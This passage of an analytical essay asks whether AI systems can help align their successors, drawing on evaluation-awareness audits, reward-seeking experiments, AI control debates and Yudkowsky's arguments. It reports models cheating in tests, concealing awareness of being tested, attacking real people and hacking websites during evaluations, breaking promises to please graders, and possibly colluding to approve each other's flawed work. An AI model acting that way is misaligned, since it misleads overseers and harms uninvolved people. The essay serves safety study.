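The figure for a safe model is 0.8, so the experiments barely distinguish a safe model from a scheming one. Ten favourable papers would lower the chance of scheming only from 30% to 26%.

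This is a worst case. A model can consider that it is in a test and carry on as before, and the 96% figure is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 is scheming. The more important measure is how often the suspicion changes what the model does, which Anthropic looked for in its own audits by examining the model's internal computations. It found that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how far to discount the audits.

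A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, then added one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. An explicit announcement is also a much stronger hint than most tests give.

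Developers can't solve the problem by setting aside the tests that a model openly recognises, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. AISI found that the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Anthropic wrote of its own audits that it had chosen its main case studies from transcripts in which the model didn't mention being tested, but that this was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

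In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the task. The researchers found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

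Good behaviour is more ambiguous. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5 in that investigation, and that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains it. Anyone assessing safety needs to know which it was, because only better training would be a reason to expect the improvement to last outside the test.

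Anthropic's August report similarly depends on one premise. It divides the risk into several types of misalignment. For each, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, another LessWrong post, points out that many of the arguments for low numbers depend on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining oversight. If that claim is true, not having seen severe misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any, but if it is false, several of the numbers could be too low at once.

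Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of its others would fail too. It also lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This openness helps readers see which premise to challenge. Mowshowitz thought the premise was probably true for now, but doubted that Anthropic would notice if models misbehaved. In one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a later review.

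### Two remedies and the gap in each

People can't rely on later research to correct a false verdict in time, so Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do the hard-to-supervise tasks well on the first attempt. Agents can't learn to do this from grades given by people whose own judgement is flawed, which leaves two approaches.

One approach is generalisation, training agents on related tasks that people can grade and hoping the skill carries over. Suppose developers want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which is easy to score. The agent might learn a lot about what drives models' behaviour. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict the results of bad tests. To check whether the skill had carried over, the developers would need a way to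 grade the experiments the agent designed, which they lacked to begin with.

Bowkis and colleagues disagree with people who take AI models' skill at writing as a sign that training on checkable tasks will eventually improve judgement of every kind. Good writing is hard to define, but people can recognise it, so developers could train models for it directly. Their success at writing is therefore weak evidence of how models will do on tasks where people's judgement is unreliable.

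Developers could validate the training task if they had a theory that reliably predicted how skills carry over, or a better way of judging the real task. Scalable oversight, the other approach, aims to provide the latter. Splitting a hard judgement may make each part easier, but Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods have no good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are connected.

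Debate between two AIs, for instance, treats the disputed claim as a chain of deductions. If every step is right, so is the conclusion, and a judge can settle the debate by checking one disputed step. But a safety assessment combines probabilities, and the total can be wrong even when each part is correct. A judge who checked the ten papers in the example one at a time would find no errors and could still approve an estimate of 0.04%. An opposing AI could point out the shared assumption, but the judge would then have to decide how likely it was to be false.

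Researchers can study this difficulty without a dangerous AI. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether agents can forecast sets of events that tend to happen together, and whether they can continue real research projects whose outcomes they haven't seen. Another proposal is to have one team's AI hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team tries to find them with AI help. Engineers who write safety cases also have techniques for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another, though these help only with dependencies that someone has thought of.

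### How much of this is special to AI

Bowkis and colleagues grant that human alignment research has the same flaw. People would also have to rely on proxies, and human researchers share assumptions too, as the physicists who believed in the aether did. People assessing a superintelligence without any AI help could still make every mistake in the worked example. This part of the argument is therefore a reason for caution about deploying such a system at all, whoever did the research. The argument that automation makes matters worse depends on a further claim by Bowkis and colleagues, that AI errors are harder to spot and more alike than human errors. Nobody has yet measured this for alignment research.

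Making each new agent only slightly more capable than the last might limit the damage. Methods that worked on the last agent would then be more likely to work on the new one, and a mistake may become visible while it can still be corrected.

But smaller steps also mean more assessments. If each assessment had an independent 2% chance of wrongly passing a scheming agent, the chance of at least one mistake over ten generations would be about 18%. An agent that got through would help to assess its successor. Anthropic's report also lists the possibility that models' abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale, in which case a step that looked small might be large.

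The company could also rely on fewer, stronger experiments, so that there are fewer hidden connections between them to miss. In the extreme case, a single experiment would settle whether the agent was scheming, but no such experiment exists yet. The company could instead ask an agent to pick out the most important papers from a large collection, but it would then have to trust the agent's judgement.

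Bowkis and colleagues propose a more ambitious version, which they call compactification. An agent would periodically write a few new pieces of research meant to capture the findings of a whole collection. Another agent would read only these and try to predict the original papers' conclusions, with more accurate predictions earning a higher score. People would have much less to check. However, the score rewards agreement with the original collection, so if those papers share a false assumption, a good summary will probably contain it too, though reviewers would have a better chance of noticing it in a few papers than in thousands.

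## Whether the AI must be aligned before it can help

Bowkis and colleagues assume that the AI isn't working against the people who use it. Yudkowsky thinks nobody could safely assume this about an AI capable of solving the problem. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to kill everyone. He doesn't set out the circularity argument in one place there, but several of his points combine into it:

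1. An AI that could work out how to align superintelligence would know things that people don't, and could mislead them.
2. People couldn't check its work well enough to notice.
3. They could therefore use the work safely only if they had good reason to trust the AI.
4. To have good reason to trust it, they would need to have solved alignment, which is what they wanted the AI for.

The claim about checking comes mainly from point 30, where Yudkowsky discusses a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He argues that if an AI finds a way to do this that people couldn't find, it must know something about the world that they don't, so they can't use their own knowledge to predict everything its plan would do. He thinks an AI whose plans people could fully understand in advance would have to be much weaker than people in that field.

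Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that carried out such a task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he doubts that present techniques can achieve even that. Supporters of the plan therefore can't answer him just by saying that rough alignment would be enough.

Point 30 is about plans that an AI carries out in the world. A research paper is easier to check, because people can read it, repeat its experiments and try its method on a weaker model first. This advantage ends when a company applies the method to a system that could kill everyone if the method failed. Yudkowsky calls this the first critical try, and thinks most of the danger comes from having to succeed on that try.

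### How capable the helper must be

Leike proposed a helper of roughly human ability, which should need less alignment than a superintelligence. Yudkowsky thinks such a compromise usually produces a system that is safe but useless. He writes that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. He argues that if people aren't close to solving a problem, they need an AI that can do things they can't.

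Another part of the essay weakens this reply. Yudkowsky says that ordinary human science could solve alignment with 100 years and unlimited retries. On that view, people lack time and second chances more than intelligence. AI researchers only as good as the best people but 100 times as fast could do 100 years of thinking in one year. Running many copies would help too, though some experiments take a fixed amount of time.

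AI helpers couldn't give researchers unlimited retries with a real superintelligence. They could run many more experiments on weaker systems, but Yudkowsky expects these to miss much of the problem. He guesses that around half of superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear naturally only after AI has begun to deceive its operators. Researchers could try to produce those problems earlier in a laboratory, but he thinks this would work only if they foresaw all the dangerous ones, reproduced them, and found solutions that still worked on a real superintelligence.

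Carlsmith thinks an AI able to take control from people would also be able to do alignment research as well as top human experts. If so, somebody would probably have an AI with that skill before any loss of control, though they might not be able to get it to use the skill for them.

Carlsmith also acknowledges that the plan could become circular. Building the first trustworthy helper might take more conceptual research than people could do alone, so they would need AI help to build it. He is cautiously optimistic that they can avoid this, because he expects the helper to require mostly empirical research of the kind people already do. If he is wrong, Yudkowsky's objection applies even to a helper far short of superintelligence.

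### Using an AI without trusting it

People can check some research by an AI they don't trust. If a person has confirmed that a formal statement means what it should, a proof checker can verify the AI's proof of it. The premise that people can't check the AI's work is much more plausible for an overall safety assessment, where even honestly written papers can combine into a wrong estimate.

One writer, who reassessed Yudkowsky's list point by point in 2026, thought point 30 was wrong. The writer's AI models were much better than the writer at finding security flaws and could test dozens of unusual cases overnight, but the writer could have understood almost everything they did if the models had explained it. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky's argument concerns an AI that is strategically trying to get around its user, and a design so complicated that people might need months or years to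 understand it.

The example shows that an AI can be more useful than a person and still be understandable. But the writer relied on the models to explain their findings and leave out nothing important. Point 30 depends only on people being unable to tell what is missing, not on the AI's ideas being hard to understand.

When people can't judge a piece of work directly (which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation), they can judge how it was produced (process-focused evaluation). A reader who can't check every step of a colleague's research still has some evidence that the colleague is careful and honest. For an AI, similar evidence could come from its internal computations and from its behaviour on similar work that people can check. A scheming AI could interfere with both kinds of evidence, and could also sabotage the research or withhold its best work.

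In the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Shlegeris wrote that AI control includes getting useful research out of AIs that are scheming against their users. If this works, people won't have to trust the AI even when they can't fully check its output. He acknowledged that the field had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes, because that was technically simpler, and was only beginning to study how to get useful research from such AIs.

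One safeguard is to have AIs with different goals check each other's work. Yudkowsky expects this to fail once they are advanced enough to cooperate, since one AI could approve another's bad design in return for a share of the gains. His argument relies on abilities well beyond those of a human-level helper, so it is a better reason to doubt such checks for superintelligence than for the first AIs that do alignment research.

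A misaligned AI might also want some alignment research to succeed. One commenter pointed out that a superintelligence could be as dangerous to earlier AIs as to people, and Carlsmith expects that a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for its own purposes. Both people and the AI would then want to know how to control a successor's goals, but the AI would want the successor to pursue the AI's goals instead of people's.

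### A chain of AI generations

Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* proposes that people build an AI whose task is to make a somewhat more capable and still trustworthy successor, which would then do the same, so that no single AI has to align superintelligence. Clymer thinks people should concentrate on replacing themselves safely and leave most of the later work to AI. He estimates that AIs working at ten times human speed would do five years' worth of research in just six months.

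He sets two conditions for handing over to AIs. They must be more capable than the people they replace at everything the task requires, and more trustworthy, by which he means roughly as safe as they appear in tests. He expects trustworthiness to be harder to verify. He compares the AIs with continued human supervision, under which people also make mistakes and leak secrets. This makes the standard easier to meet, but the chain could meet it and still end in disaster if people would have failed too.

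Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl to explain why errors needn't build up along the chain. Each new generation nudges the ball, but if the nudge is small, the AIs notice and fix the problem, and the ball rolls back to the centre. He doesn't know whether alignment works like this.

The comparison depends on how much of the drift can be detected and corrected, as a made-up calculation shows. Suppose each generation adds five units of drift away from what people want, then removes half of all the drift present. The total at the end of a generation never rises above five units, however long the chain. Without correction, it would reach 100 units after 20 generations. Now suppose that no test can detect one of the five new units. The detectable drift levels off at four units, so test results stay reassuring, but 20 units of undetected drift build up over 20 generations.

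Clymer thinks that varied AIs, such as a population of simulated Yudkowskys, could notice each other's faults. He considers the objection that the simulations might pretend to be aligned until they could derail the process. He answers that it might be possible to detect an AI that planned to do its six-month tasks safely and then defect when it got to create its successor. Detecting such a plan wouldn't reveal an error that all the AIs honestly shared.

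Wentworth's objection to adding more stages applies to this chain. The last generation of AI before superintelligence has to solve the alignment of superintelligence. The generation before that has to make sure it does so and keep it from killing anyone. Each earlier generation has to do the same for its successor, as do the people who built the first AI.

This is right about what the chain requires, but the early generations don't all need to know the final solution. A teacher can train students who later solve problems the teacher couldn't. But the early generations do have to pass on a determination to get the answer right, even when a convincing wrong answer would satisfy everyone. If that determination survives each step, the chain could work without anyone at the start understanding superintelligence, but later generations may not restore it once it is lost.

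Wentworth also doubts that methods that work on one generation of AI will work on the next. He imagines an AI that reasons by simulating a whole society instead of writing out a short line of thought. People could read only a tiny part of the record, and summarising it accurately would be a difficult research problem. Some members of the simulated society would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole was aligned. Reading their discussions wouldn't reveal much about what the system would do, just as a charity's internal discussions about poverty may have little to do with its effects.

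The writer who reassessed Yudkowsky's list was more hopeful about aligning models in small steps. In the writer's view, techniques that worked on GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, as long as people can handle the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and then to the next model. A commenter replied that danger might not rise smoothly even if ability did. One model could be safe, and the next, only slightly more capable, could be the first able to fake its test results without being caught.

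### An AI that isn't trying to be right

An AI can fail as a research helper because it makes honest mistakes or because it isn't trying to find the truth. One of Greenblatt's commenters drew this distinction, describing the second kind of AI as trying less to find the truth than to do something else, such as appear to succeed. The circularity argument is about motives, so an AI that tried hard and still got alignment wrong would be evidence for the predictions about quality and checking, but not for the circularity argument.

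The commenter's description also covers an AI between an honest researcher and a schemer, one that has no plan against people but cares only about how its work is graded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming.

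Reward-seeking is hard to measure because an honest model and a model trained to please the grader behave identically when the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues therefore varied what they taught models about the grader. They took checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from earlier and later in one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, made two versions of each, and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One version's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other version's documents swapped these preferences.

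The models then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later checkpoint had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw the documents, so the documents didn't make it less honest. It became far more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

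Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The researchers had also tested the method on models they trained to please the grader, users or leadership, and on short programming tasks it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

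These checkpoints had received no safety training, so the results don't show how often the released o3 or newer models seek reward. The experiments also covered only coding, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. But Højmark and colleagues cite a related finding from the training of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs that it was thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. This is weaker evidence of reward seeking than if the model had sided with the grader.

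In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the finding on another model, but didn't find the effect when comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning. This was one person's course project, but it is a reason not to assume that such training always produces reward-seeking. The effect may depend on how much training a model receives, how capable it is or which tasks it trains on.

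### Why reward-seeking might spread

If reward-seeking does increase in training, the cause could be simple. Reinforcement learning makes whatever a model did in its high-scoring attempts more common, including habits that the developer never meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to study how traits spread through a population. In its simplest form, the equation is:

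change in how common a trait is = covariance of the trait with success ÷ average success

The covariance is positive when attempts with the trait tend to score higher. Suppose the trait is working out what the grader rewards, and a model does this in 1% of its attempts. Those attempts score 0.6 on average and the others score 0.5, so the covariance is 0.00099 and the average score is 0.501. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its score, the trait's share of attempts rises by the covariance divided by the average score. That is about 0.002, which takes the share from 1% to 1.2%. After 25 such rounds the trait appears in about half of all attempts, and after 50 in about 99%.

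Real training is more complicated, but *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* also includes a small simulation that behaves this way. The simulated model earned reward only for the quality of its actions. A trait that didn't affect the reward still became more common when it tended to accompany good actions, and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. The trait couldn't spread if no action displayed it at the start.

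Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model.

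If a model trains for 1,000 rounds on one kind of task, a habit that suits only that task can be reinforced in all 1,000. If those rounds are split evenly across 100 kinds of task, each specialised habit can be reinforced in only ten, but a habit of working out what the grader will reward can still be reinforced in all 1,000. In the toy model, reward-seeking came to dominate when the training was varied enough, even if it was very rare at first.

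This is awkward for developers, because adding more varied situations is the standard way to stop a model from learning the wrong goal. It works when the wrong goal leads to low scores in some of the new situations. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well in all of them, so training has nothing to correct. These are predictions from simplified models, and nobody has shown that varied training had this effect on the leading commercial systems.

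A reward-seeking AI could still be very useful when its grader is reliable. Anthropic's automated researchers, for example, improved alignment methods while also looking for ways to cheat. Reward-seeking is much more dangerous on questions that graders judge badly, because the AI would aim for the answer they prefer. That work needs an AI that tries to be right even when nobody can tell whether it is. This supports a weaker version of the circularity argument, but leaves open whether developers can give a human-level AI this one property without first solving alignment for superintelligence.

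### Two readings of the record since 2022

The writer who reassessed Yudkowsky's list in 2026 agreed with most of it but ended up less impressed by his overall case. The writer thought events had favoured Christiano, who had expected developers to train AI on many short tasks and AI to work with people to speed up research before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky's arguments often depended on terms such as "powerful" and "far out-of-distribution", which made it hard to say whether any particular model was evidence against them.

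One example was Yudkowsky's claim that an AI pursuing almost any goal has reason to resist correction, since it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. The writer observed that current agents generally accept new instructions halfway through a task and don't try to stop people from changing them. A commenter replied that current models don't pursue goals very consistently, and that resistance might appear as they become more consistent. The commenter added that this might happen only after AI had solved the main problems, which is roughly what supporters of the plan hope for.

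The commenters disagreed most directly about alignment research. One said that AI companies were training models in skills that are profitable and easy to grade, such as programming, and that the models were still very poor at conceptual work. Another answered that automated safety research had produced stronger published results than automated research on making AI more capable, citing Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment. The first commenter replied that this wasn't the kind of work needed to align superintelligence.

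Anthropic's experiments show that an AI can give some help with alignment research before it is fully aligned. Yudkowsky didn't claim otherwise, though, and the AI worked on problems that people had already defined and could score. Claude Sonnet 5 improved a slightly stronger model, but that doesn't show that one generation of AI would find faults in the next that nobody had listed.

Yudkowsky has often replied to such evidence that a person can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. The reassessment's author objected that other people had predicted much of the path correctly and disagreed with Yudkowsky about where it would land. Their success is a reason to take their views seriously, but it doesn't settle what happens at levels of ability that no model has reached. If an AI behaves well only until it can gain from behaving badly, both sides should expect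 it to have a good record until then.

The circularity argument is harder to judge because there is no dated forecast of when an AI will be capable enough for it to apply. There is a dated forecast about whether people will be able to inspect an AI, which is one way they might come to trust it without relying on what it tells them. One commenter recalled that in September 2022 Yudkowsky had bet in a prediction market on whether, by the end of 2026, people would understand any useful pattern inside a language model that would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. His trade lowered the market's probability to 25%.
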